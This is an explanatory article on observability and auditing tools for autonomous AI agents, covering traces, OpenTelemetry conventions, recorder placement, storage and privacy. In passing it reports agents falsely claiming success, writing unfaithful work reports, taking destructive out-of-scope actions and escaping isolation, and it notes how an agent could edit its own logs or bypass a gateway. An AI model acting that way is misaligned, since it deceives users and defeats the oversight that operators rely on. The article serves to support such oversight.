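# Observability and Auditing Tools for Failures of Autonomous AI Agents

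## What an agent run consists of and how it fails

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it produces a final answer. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and search through documents. A single run can involve hundreds of actions with nobody watching, so the people responsible for it need records to learn what happened. Observability, a term from software engineering, is the ability to understand a system through the data it emits. Auditing means checking those data to see what the system did and whether it had permission to do it. Both are harder with agents than with ordinary software because an agent can fail while every component reports that it is working.

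### The loop and the records it leaves

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a program, query a service or change something outside the model. The software carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, even if that message reports adding a file that doesn't exist.

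The harness is the software around the model that supplies the instructions and tools and carries out the actions. A failure can start in either the harness or the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together.

An agent can also delegate parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. In Anthropic's agent software, each sub-agent works in its own conversation and returns only its final message to the parent agent. This keeps the parent's prompt short, but the parent then works from a summary and may never see the evidence behind it. The records of a run can also end up in separate places. To determine which files an agent had read, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had to collect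 the sub-agents' session records and merge them into the main one, because each company's command-line tool stores them differently.

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself. The standard vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for collecting such data from any vendor's software. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular request. A span records one unit of work, such as a model call or tool call, with its start and end times. Each span also holds the identifier of the span that started it, which lets a trace join the spans of one request into a tree.

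A transcript is the readable text of a run: instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. A trace can record the timing and status of every step without any of that text, so it is useful to distinguish the two, although Anthropic uses the terms interchangeably.

### Why a healthy system can hide a failed run

Operators of ordinary software watch for crashes, slow responses and error codes. A web service answers each request with a status code, and 200 means success. Spans have a similar status field. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the status is "Error" if an error occurred in the operation, "Unset" if the operation finished without one, and "Ok" if a developer has explicitly marked it as successful. By default, then, the field shows whether the operation finished without an error, but not whether anyone wanted it done.

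Even before agents, software could be available and still do the wrong thing. The OpenTelemetry primer gives the example of an online shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put black shoes in the cart when a customer asks for them. In ordinary software, though, programmers write the steps in advance and can test them. Steinder and Franke (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that agents remove this safeguard because the model picks the steps during the run and may pick different ones next time from the same input. The usual health checks cannot distinguish a correct response from an incorrect one when both return HTTP status 200.

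*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei et al., 2026) describes two failures. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no new one. In the second, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Every tool call in both runs can return success, in which case a monitor that looks for errors would flag neither failure.

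Tools can mislead an agent in the same way. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. *SilentProbe* (2026) documents a job-search service that accepts "part_time" and "temporary" as job types but returns status 200 and zero results for "internship". An agent that trusts the response will conclude there are no internships.

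Failures are also harder to diagnose when the symptom appears long after the error. Steinder and Franke describe an agent that reads an outdated memory entry at step 3 but does not visibly fail until step 18. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured this delay on Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. The median delay was 6 steps for faulty decisions and 8.5 for misread tool results, though the latter figure comes from only ten runs.

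Agents usually don't recover from their mistakes during a run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the agent never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% its reasoning never flagged the error. Language models labelled the runs, so these percentages may not be exact.

### Four kinds of failure

Agent failures fall into four broad kinds: runtime faults, wrong decisions, false reports of success, and actions outside the permitted scope. They can occur together, and one often leads to another.

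A runtime fault is a breakdown in the systems around the model, such as when a service takes too long to respond, a tool disappears, or an update renames a parameter so that the old call no longer works. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults of this sort into 24 multi-step tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so even the 58.8% somewhat overstates how well they detect faults. Adding an instruction to check each result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models tested. The six models in the study, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best of late 2026, and stronger models may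 detect more faults.

An agent can make a wrong decision even when its tools work. The scheduling agent that cancelled too early had working software and clear instructions but acted in the wrong order. Such mistakes tend to come first in a chain of errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Many of the bad tool calls an investigator sees therefore probably result from an earlier bad decision.

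*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, where an agent announces a result that the system's state contradicts. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database contains no such refund. Among failed runs on a benchmark of simulated customer service, Advani classed 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases as false success. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This difference suggests that independent checking helps, although the domains also differ in other ways.

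Newer models have the same problem. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files small enough to fit in the models' working memory. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed that its review was complete or did not mention the unopened files.

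Agents also make false reports in everyday work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, the agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the effect was false, as the user discovered after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

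Actions outside the permitted scope are failures even when the task gets done. Steinder and Franke imagine an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission to delete records in bulk. Wang and colleagues add misuse of borrowed credentials and actions beyond an agent's assigned privileges, and they note that the cause may be malicious input rather than a malfunction of the agent. In a grave real case in July 2026, agents meant to run in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test of the final result can miss such failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports between 3 and 14 runs that counted as solved although the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action.

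### The refund of order A

Two experiments supply the parts of a simple example. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, built workflows in which an agent must update record A but receives a valid reference that leads to record B. Wang and colleagues tested a refund agent that had two order records to choose from. Suppose, then, that a customer wants a refund for order A, and the run goes like this:

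| Step | What happens | Recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the request and retrieves a list of order references | Success |
| 2 | The agent picks a reference that points to order B | Success |
| 3 | The agent checks the refund policy and passes the reference on | Success |
| 4 | A lookup tool turns the reference into the record of order B | Success |
| 5 | The refund tool refunds order B | Success |
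| 6 | A final check finds order A unchanged and order B refunded | Error |

The failure began at step 2, but nothing looks broken there because the reference is genuine and appears in the same list as the right one. Order B first appears as the target at step 4, and the harm happens at step 5. Someone working backwards from the error will reach the refund tool first and may well blame it, although it did exactly what the agent requested. Without step 6, the run would probably have ended with a message that the refund was complete, and the company would have learned of the mistake from one of the two customers.

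Late discovery also limits repair. In the order-processing tasks of Wang and colleagues, every update leaves a permanent audit entry, so an agent that changes the wrong order can correct its status but cannot erase the record of the change. Across 96 runs of these and similar tasks, most with a deliberately planted fault, repair after a failed final check raised the share of runs with a correct end state from 25.0% to 99.0%, but the share free of unsafe operations stayed at 50.0%.

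### Detection, localisation and the sufficiency of the record

Zhu and Pu separate three questions that people investigating agents often confuse: whether a run failed, where the failure began, and whether the available evidence supports any single origin.

Detection means deciding whether the run failed. In the refund case, the final check does this by comparing the order that should have changed with the order that did, without examining steps 1 to 5.

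Localisation means identifying the component and the step where the failure began, here the agent's choice at step 2. Diagnostic tools tend to pick a step that is too late in the run. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that diagnoses failed runs of coding agents. When the tool picked the wrong step, that step came after the true origin in 81% of cases, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. An early planning error often causes no visible change from correct to incorrect behaviour, so the tool picks the step where the consequences appear.

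Sufficiency concerns whether the record itself contains enough information to identify where an error originated. Suppose the trace of the refund run lists every step with its time and status but omits which reference the agent picked. The final error can still be detected, but the wrong reference might equally have come from the planning component or from a faulty memory entry, and the trace would look the same in both cases. Zhu and Pu constructed 108 pairs of runs to demonstrate this precisely. The two runs in a pair have the same task, symptom and final error, and differ only in the component that introduced the wrong reference. When the researchers removed the chosen reference from the records, the two records in each pair became identical, so any answer that names one origin is a guess, even if it happens to be right.

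Language models often name an origin for a failure even when the evidence does not point to a single one. Zhu and Pu told five models to answer that the evidence was insufficient in such cases. When the ambiguous records were very sparse, no model named an origin. When they kept plenty of other detail, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Models seem more likely to give a confident diagnosis when a record looks complete, even if it lacks the fact needed to identify the origin.

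After a failure, an operator can improve a final check or a diagnostic tool and apply it to the same record again. A fact missing from the record is harder to recover. Repeating the run and watching more closely may not reveal it because, as Steinder and Franke point out, an agent can take a different path each time it receives identical inputs. On the second attempt, for example, the agent may refund order A.

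## How a run is recorded

A recorder has to capture the deciding facts during the run. It can sit in the agent's own code, in the harness, at a gateway that relays the agent's traffic, or in the operating system. Its location largely determines whether it can capture those facts, and also affects how easily the agent could alter the record.

### Where a recorder can sit

Developers can record calls to a function by wrapping it in another function. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that replaces each public method of an agent with such a wrapper. When the program calls the method, the wrapper writes a start event with the time and a summary of the arguments. It then runs the original method and writes a second event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method raises an error, the wrapper records it and passes it on. AgentTrace also uses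 automatic patching, which replaces functions in widely used libraries, to record web requests and database queries without changes to the agent's code.

A recorder inside the code can capture values that never leave the program. It misses activity in libraries it doesn't patch and in separate programs that the agent starts. It can also affect the run. For example, when a model's reply contains a marked reasoning section, AgentTrace logs that section and returns only the rest of the reply to the program.

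An agent that can run code in the same process as its recorder could alter its own records. NOOA, a research harness from the chip maker NVIDIA, lets the model write Python with access to the live agent. NVIDIA warns that NOOA's code checks do not stop a program that is trying to escape, because ordinary Python functions can open any file. Unless the operator isolates the model's code and sends the records elsewhere, that code could remove a recording wrapper or edit a local log.

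Recording in the harness usually relies on hooks, external programs that the harness starts at set points, such as before a tool call. The software company Elastic recommends hooks in Cursor, a coding tool, so that investigators can tell whether a person or a model issued a command. Because the harness carries out the actions, a hook can record the exact call. But it receives only the data that the harness's developers chose to pass on. For example, the open-source agent Hermes does not give its hooks the finished prompt, according to *Limitations*, a page about a recording plugin for Hermes. The plugin can attach the list of messages instead, which is enough for about 95% of questions about what the model saw, by its documentation's estimate.

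Hooks run as separate programs, which makes tampering harder but still possible. A coding agent usually works with its user's permissions, so it can probably edit any hook settings and log files that the user can.

A gateway relays requests between the agent and the model, or between the agent and its tools. A gateway in front of the model can record every full prompt and reply, as well as each tool result once the harness sends it back in the next prompt. NVIDIA's *Observe Agents* lists logs from such a gateway among the formats its collection service accepts. A model gateway has no direct record of what a command did on the agent's machine, and if the harness shortens a result, the gateway receives only the shortened version. Ordinary network inspection captures far less because, as Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* points out, the encrypted connection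 to a model looks the same whatever the agent does next.

If the gateway runs on a separate machine, the agent cannot edit the gateway's records without credentials for that machine. But the agent may be able to bypass the gateway by connecting directly to models and tools, unless the operator blocks other routes and keeps their passwords at the gateway.

Recorders in the operating system can follow the programs that an agent starts. AlSayyad and colleagues point to AgentSight, which matches prompts with events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs in the kernel. Such a recorder can capture the files and network connections that a script opens, even if the agent wrote the script a moment earlier. But kernel events reveal little about an action's purpose. In the refund example, they would show a connection to the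 payment service but not which order the agent refunded. An agent with ordinary user rights normally cannot switch the recorder off, but an agent with administrator rights can.

### From a tool call to storage

In step 5 of the refund run, the agent calls the refund tool. A recorder in the code saves the start time and arguments, and gives the new span its own identifier, the trace's identifier and a link to the parent span. When the tool returns, the recorder adds the duration, status and result.

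The recorder then holds the finished span in memory and sends several at once, so the agent does not pause for a network request after every step. An older JavaScript library for Langfuse, an open-source tracing platform, sends a batch after 15 events and retries a failed request three times by default, according to documentation hosted by Tessl. If the process crashes before a batch is sent, the spans in memory are lost, and they may be the ones an investigator needs. AgentTrace reduces this risk by also writing a local file, but the file omits web and database requests unless the operator chooses to copy them there.

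Redaction, the removal of sensitive text, works best before the data leave the application. Langfuse's *Masking sensitive LLM data* describes a function for this purpose that developers can adapt to their own data. *Agent observability*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), also suggests early redaction and adds that a collector, a relay program inside the company's trusted network, can filter the data before passing them on. Langfuse also offers redaction on the receiving server, under a paid licence for companies that host the platform themselves, but by then any password in the data has already left the application.

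The last step is deletion. According to Langfuse's *Security FAQ*, each project can have its own retention period, and the platform deletes older data every night. If the period is 30 days and the customer still waiting for a refund complains after 40, the platform will already have deleted the trace.

### Keeping one run together

Inside a single process, the recorder can track which span is active and use it as the parent of the next one. A program on another machine can't access that record, so when the agent calls one, the caller has to send the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request, and the receiving program has to use them for its own spans. Engineers call this context propagation.

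Every program along the way has to pass on the trace context. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. AAIF reports that the MCP version of 28 July 2026 specifies where a request carries this context. Several software libraries already passed it on informally, but the agreed names let a trace continue from the agent through the tool server to any service that server calls. The same mechanism can carry extra labels, known as baggage. AAIF warns against putting prompts or secrets in baggage because it travels further than people expect.

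*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM in which five of the agents record their model and tool calls, each in its own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents that handled it. Siddharth and colleagues note that engineers could follow a request directly if the agents passed the trace context in their messages to each other.

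AAIF recommends recording a separate trace for each sub-agent, with a link recorded when the parent starts it. The parent's trace then serves as an index, and an investigator opens a sub-agent's trace only when needed. This keeps large runs readable, but if the harness fails to record a link, the parent's trace contains a sub-agent's summary and nobody can find the work behind it.

### What the open-source tools record

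Langfuse stores and displays traces from many kinds of agent. The data it captures from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, include user inputs, model responses, and tool inputs and outputs (Langfuse, 2026). Langfuse released all product features under the permissive MIT licence in June 2025, according to its *Press & Media*. The database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026 and kept that licence for the core features, so companies can still run the platform on their own servers. Some administrative functions, including server-side redaction, need the paid licence.

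MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, and Arize Phoenix, a tool for tracing and evaluating language-model applications, both store model calls, tool calls and retrieval steps as spans and display them as a tree. AAIF mentions that MLflow can display traces from the open-source agent Goose, including its token counts. As of 2025, MLflow used the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Phoenix used the Elastic License 2.0, which lets companies read, change and run the code but not offer it to others as a hosted service. Phoenix was therefore not open source in the usual sense.

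AgentTrace is a research design rather than an established product. It sorts events into method calls, model reasoning and contact with outside systems. AlSayyad and colleagues describe its overhead as low but report no measurements, and they don't give a licence or say where to download the code.

NOOA combines the harness and the recorder. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a history to which the harness adds each tool call, program output and return value. The agent can replace long stretches of this history with a summary in its prompt and still search the full events. NOOA also traces every model call, code execution and method call by default. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, and NVIDIA still called it research software with "rough edges" at version 0.0.12 in November 2026.

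Numbat, from the AI search company Perplexity, runs on the computers where employees use coding agents. Open Source For You's *Perplexity Open Sources Numbat To Secure Local AI Coding Agents* reports its release in late July 2026 under Apache 2.0. Numbat combines hooks, the agents' telemetry, and the session files they leave on disk. The session files let it reconstruct runs from before it was installed. Numbat can also block actions, but only if the operator turns this on.

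In *numbat*, McRee (2026) tested Numbat on a personal computer by asking Claude Code to scan a network. Numbat recorded the scan and matched it to a built-in rule. It can also pack such records into a case folder with a hash for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Checking the hashes later shows whether anyone has changed the folder since it was created. The check can't show whether the agent edited the records before then, which is a risk because Numbat keeps them in the user's home folder by default. An option to send records to a server as they arrive would reduce this risk.

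### How recording fails

Sometimes there is no record at all. NOOA, a harness that NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* promotes as making agents easier to trace and audit, silently disables tracing if its trace viewer is not running, and the agent carries on. That may suit a developer at a desk, but an auditor would need an alarm or a refusal to start. Numbat may have a similar gap. A post on Elektrine cautions that Numbat's status command confirms a hook's settings, not that the hook ran or delivered anything. The safest check is to run a harmless test task regularly and look for its record in storage.

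Inputs can be missing from a record that otherwise looks complete, as with the Hermes prompt. Whole model calls can be missing too. The *Limitations* page for a custom plugin for OpenClaw, another open-source agent, states that the plugin cannot create a separate span for each model call. OpenClaw's official plugin can, according to AAIF, but the same *Limitations* page reports that the official plugin may fail to load after one common installation method.

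Truncation is harder to notice because the field still contains something. AgentTrace stores summaries of arguments and results, which may omit the order reference needed for the refund diagnosis. NOOA shortens large inputs before the model reads them. Given a list of 100 numbers, it shows the model the length, the first five entries and the last five, though the model's code can work on the entire list. A log of the prompt would accurately record what the model read but would not show an error in the 50th entry.

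To save space, operators may keep only a sample of runs. Suppose a fleet completes 200,000 runs a day, five of them fail in the same rare way, and the recorder keeps a random 1%. The chance of keeping at least one of the five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. After 30 days and 150 such failures, the chance of having kept at least one is still only 78%. Keeping every run that ends in an error helps with crashes, but not with a mistaken refund in which each call returns success. A better rule is to also keep runs that moved money, deleted data or changed permissions.

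Parent links break when a program drops the trace context or a background job starts without it. The later spans then form a new trace, and the original one seems to end early. AlSayyad and colleagues list trace and span identifiers among the fields in AgentTrace's local file, but no parent identifier, so rebuilding the tree may require the exported spans.

Recorders can also store too much. Some save prompts, tool arguments and tool results by default, and these can contain passwords or personal details. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, a package that patches OpenAI's agent library, does so unless the developer changes a setting. Anyone who can read the traces can then read any passwords or personal details in them, and that may include people with no access to the original system.

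### Storage for a fleet

A rough estimate shows how much the choice of content matters. According to NVIDIA, Uber's system for detecting threats from agents handles 200,000 sessions a day across 30,000 machines. Results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, give an idea of the size of a session. Furgale and colleagues report that NOOA, using GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, used about 28 model calls and 1.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task.

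The estimate assumes that every session resembles one of these tasks, that a token takes four bytes, that a session has 60 spans of one kilobyte each before any text is added, and that nothing is compressed. It also assumes that the prompt grows evenly from almost nothing, which gives a final prompt of about 80,000 tokens.

| What the recorder keeps | Per session | Per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
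| Timing, status and identifiers | 60 KB | 12 GB | 0.36 TB |
| Each piece of text once | 0.32 MB | 64 GB | 1.9 TB |
| The full prompt at every model call | 4.4 MB | 880 GB | 26 TB |

The last row is so large because the harness resends the earlier conversation with every call. A recorder that stores only the new text needs about a fourteenth of the space, but it must be able to rebuild each prompt exactly. If the harness shortens or rearranges the conversation, the recorder must store those changes too.

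Real fleets could differ considerably. Many sessions are probably shorter than a software repair, and repeated text compresses well, so they could need less storage. But PI, another harness in the same comparison, used 2.2 million tokens per task, which would double the figure in the last row. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, even 26 TB would cost only about $660 a month. A database that can search the text quickly costs more, but for a company with 30,000 machines, the cost of disk space alone is a weak reason to discard a month of content.

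### Full content and privacy

Privacy is a stronger reason to record less, but developers of recording tools disagree on the default. OpenLIT's *Privacy and governance* describes an open-source recorder that captures full content by default so that the detailed view is useful immediately. The document suggests switching to metadata, such as tool names and file paths, when a whole team starts using the tool and prompts may be confidential. AAIF prefers to start with metadata and capture raw content only for sampled runs, for failures or in an explicit debugging mode.

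AAIF's approach exposes less data, but it works poorly for failures that nobody notices at the time. When the second customer complains about the refund, it is too late to capture content from that run. An operator can avoid this problem by keeping full content for a short period, letting only a few people read it, and then deleting it from every run that no check or person has flagged. The period has to be longer than the usual delay before a complaint.

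AAIF also proposes a compromise called a context receipt. For each run, the recorder stores the versions of the prompt and tool list, the identifiers and versions of the documents that the agent retrieved, and the number of tokens they added. An investigator can then look up what the agent read, so the trace doesn't need its own copy of the text. This works only while the original systems still hold those versions.

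Redaction can be selective as well. AAIF's sample record of a tool call replaces all the arguments with a redaction mark, which protects the customer but hides which order the agent chose. A recorder could instead replace each order reference with a code calculated using a secret key. The same reference would always produce the same code, so an investigator could follow it from step 2 to step 5 without learning the order number. Order numbers are easy to guess, so without a secret key, anybody could calculate the codes for all of them.

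The record should clearly mark whatever an operator leaves out. OpenLIT labels each session with its capture mode, so an auditor who finds no message text can tell that the recorder was set to omit it.

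## Common formats for agent traces

A semantic convention is an agreed set of names and meanings for the fields of a trace. Without one, two recorders can log the same refund but store the tool's name under different fields, such as `tool` and `function_name`, so a single search can't cover both records. If both recorders follow the same convention, a detection rule written for one agent should also work on another.

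### What a convention fixes and leaves open

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI use field names that mostly begin with `gen_ai`. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for each kind of span, with their data types and requirement levels. A recorder must always supply Required fields, and must supply Conditionally Required fields when a stated condition holds, such as an error. It should normally supply Recommended fields, and it supplies Opt-In fields only if somebody turns them on.

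Some definitions are precise. For example, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` is a whole number that includes tokens the provider read from its cache. Without that rule, two recorders could report very different totals for the same prompt.

The convention leaves much unspecified, however. Developers choose the tool names, so one company's `refund_order` may be another's `issue_refund`. The recorder infers the provider's name, which may be wrong because many companies serve other companies' models through the same interface. No field defines a correct refund. The convention does have a standard event for evaluation results, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which holds a score and a label, but the operator has to run a check to produce them.

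A convention is also different from OTLP, OpenTelemetry's protocol for sending telemetry. Two platforms can both accept OTLP and still expect different field names.

### Spans for agents, models and tools

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines three kinds of span above the level of a single model call. One of these, `create_agent`, records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service. If the application supplies the agent's version, the span can include it, which helps an investigator tell whether a failure began with an update.

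An `invoke_agent` span covers an agent's work on a task. Its kind is `CLIENT` if the agent runs on a remote service and `INTERNAL` if it runs in the same process as the program that called it. The span must include the operation and the provider, as well as the agent's name and the conversation identifier when they are available.

An `invoke_workflow` span groups several agents that work together. A recorder should omit this span if it can't distinguish a workflow from an agent. For example, recorders for the agent framework CrewAI should report a workflow because CrewAI has a separate concept of a "crew", but recorders for Google's Agent Development Kit should not, because it treats a workflow as another agent. A missing workflow span therefore doesn't show that only one agent was involved.

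The span for a model call is usually named `chat` followed by the model's name. Besides token counts, it has separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that replied. These can differ because a general model name may refer to a specific dated version. Another field gives the reason the model stopped, such as `stop` for a finished answer or `tool_calls` for a request to use a tool.

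An `execute_tool` span records the execution of a tool. Only the operation field is always Required. The tool's name is Recommended, and its arguments and result are Opt-In. Applications often run tools in their own code, where automatic recorders may miss them, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to write these spans by hand.

### Message content only by choice

OpenTelemetry's early *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed recorders to capture prompts and replies as long as users could turn this off. The later text recommends, but does not strictly require, that recorders capture instructions, inputs and outputs only if the user opts in. The recorders from Traceloop and OpenLIT capture content by default.

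OpenTelemetry describes three options for handling content in traces. The default is to record none. The second is to put it on the spans, which suits test systems with manageable amounts of data. The third is to store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the operator can then restrict access to the content separately.

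The third option is useful for rare failures because a recorder that supports an upload function should call it even if the operator's sampling drops the span. The text of a run can therefore be saved even when its trace is not. But the text may then be hard to find. The same document still has a "TODO" where it should explain how to record references to stored content, so companies have to invent their own fields.

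### Calls through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has its own tracing conventions. According to Elastic, a span's name is the MCP method followed by its target, so a call to a refund tool is named `tools/call refund_order`. The agent's side produces a `CLIENT` span and the tool server produces a `SERVER` span. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that additional fields record the MCP session, the protocol version and the type of connection.

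The agent's request joins the two spans by carrying the trace context in its `_meta` field, as a value called `traceparent`. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, this value contains a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span and a flag.

A recorder for the agent and another for MCP could both create a span for the same tool call. To prevent this, under the conventions the MCP recorder should add its fields to the existing tool span if there is one, according to Greptime. The same refund can therefore appear as `execute_tool refund_order` in one system and `tools/call refund_order` in another, and both names follow the conventions.

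MCP tool calls can also fail silently. OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, points out that a failed tool can return a successful protocol response with `isError: true` inside it. Unless the recorder checks that value, the span won't show the failure.

### The refund run as a trace

The table shows how the refund of order A could look under these conventions if the refund tool sits behind MCP and the other tools run locally. It leaves out the other model calls, which have the same fields as span 3. Every span also has start and end times, a status and identifiers.

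| Span | Parent | Span name | Main fields in a default setup | Fields that a default setup omits, with their content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent refund-agent` | `gen_ai.operation.name` = `invoke_agent`; `gen_ai.agent.name` = `refund-agent` | `gen_ai.input.messages`: the request to refund order A |
| 2 | 1 | `execute_tool list_order_refs` | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `list_order_refs` | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: references to orders A and B |
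| 3 | 1 | `chat example-model` | `gen_ai.request.model` = `example-model`; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` = `["tool_calls"]` | `gen_ai.output.messages`: the chosen reference, which leads to order B |
| 4 | 1 | `execute_tool check_refund_policy` | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `check_refund_policy` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: the same reference |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool lookup_order` | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `lookup_order` | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: the record of order B |
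| 6 | 1 | `tools/call refund_order` (client) | `mcp.method.name` = `tools/call`; `gen_ai.tool.name` = `refund_order` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: order B |
| 7 | 6 | `tools/call refund_order` (server) | `mcp.method.name` = `tools/call`; `gen_ai.tool.name` = `refund_order` | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: refund complete |
| 8 | 1 | `execute_tool verify_refund` | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `verify_refund`; `error.type` = `wrong_order` | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: order A unchanged, order B refunded |

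The default trace includes the name of every tool but doesn't identify either order. A correct refund would produce almost the same trace, apart from times, identifiers, token counts and the error on span 8. The operator can therefore detect the failure but has no evidence that it began at span 3.

Even detecting the failure depends on how the developer wrote the final check. If the check runs normally and returns "the orders do not match", its span would have no error. To catch the mismatch, the developer has to make the check report it as an error or write a rule that reads the result.

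Finding the origin requires at least three of the omitted fields. The result on span 2 shows whether the list described both references correctly. If it did not, the list tool was at fault rather than the model. The output on span 3 shows which reference the model chose, and the result on span 5 shows where that reference led.

The `gen_ai.input.messages` field on the last model call could supply all three facts. The harness resends the conversation with each model call, and the standard message format can hold tool calls, their arguments and their results, so this field would contain the whole chain unless the harness had shortened the conversation. It is also among the most sensitive fields in the trace. None of the fields in the table records who authorised the refund, even when all of them are turned on.

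### OpenInference

Several companies created their own field names before OpenTelemetry's conventions could describe agents. One of them, Arize AI, which makes the tracing tool Phoenix, created OpenInference. Arize AI's *OpenInference* describes the format as a set of conventions and plugins that complements OpenTelemetry. It uses ordinary OpenTelemetry spans but with different fields. For example, it records each span's type in `openinference.span.kind`, with values such as `AGENT`, `LLM` and `TOOL`, and the input and output text in `input.value` and `output.value`. Its recorders capture this text unless the developer hides it, so a default OpenInference trace of the refund would probably show the chosen reference.

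Mixing the two can cause trouble because their field names differ. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, reports that OpenInference's adapters replace the `gen_ai` fields with `llm` fields in spans that already follow OpenTelemetry's conventions. A platform that expects the standard names then can't find them. Groves works at Datadog, a monitoring company that competes with Arize, and calls the talk's ranking of tools personal, but anyone can check the adapters' behaviour in the raw spans.

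The two sets of names have since moved closer. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in May that Arize had offered to donate its recording code for four programming languages to OpenTelemetry. The offer excludes the OpenInference specification, which leaves OpenTelemetry's names as the common vocabulary. OpenTelemetry's collector gained a component that translates names from OpenInference and from OpenLLMetry, Traceloop's set of recorders. Arize AI's *genai-conformance* describes an option to write both sets of names and a test that compares the output with OpenTelemetry's official list. An abstract for an October talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026) still described the field as fragmented.

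### Transcript formats for evaluators

People who test agents often need the text of a run more than its timings, so their tools tend to store transcripts. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, saves the messages, tool calls and scores of each test in one log. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, from another testing framework called Harbor, is a shared layout for recording runs by different agents. It lists the steps in order, with their messages, tool calls and tool results.

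Either format would normally preserve the wrong reference in the refund run, because both mainly store the text. Storing this text is easier to accept in testing, where the orders and customers are usually invented. A transcript shows only what a remote tool returned, while a trace can continue into the tool's server and show what happened there.

### The state of the standard

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI changed in every release from v1.37 (mid-2025) to v1.41 (spring 2026). The changes below come from Greptime's summary of the releases.

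| Version | Main changes | Consequence for a detection rule |
|---|---|---|
| v1.37 | Three fields for instructions, inputs and outputs replace one event per message; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` | Rules that read the old events or provider field find nothing |
| v1.38 | An event for evaluation results; fields for tool definitions and call details | Rules can check a tool's arguments if the operator captures them |
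| v1.39 | Conventions for MCP | Rules have to recognise `tools/call` spans |
| v1.40 | A span for document retrieval; counts of cached tokens | Rules for document searches need another span type |
| v1.41 | The tool's name becomes part of the tool span's name; workflow spans; separate definitions for remote and local agents | Rules that match a span's exact name may fail |

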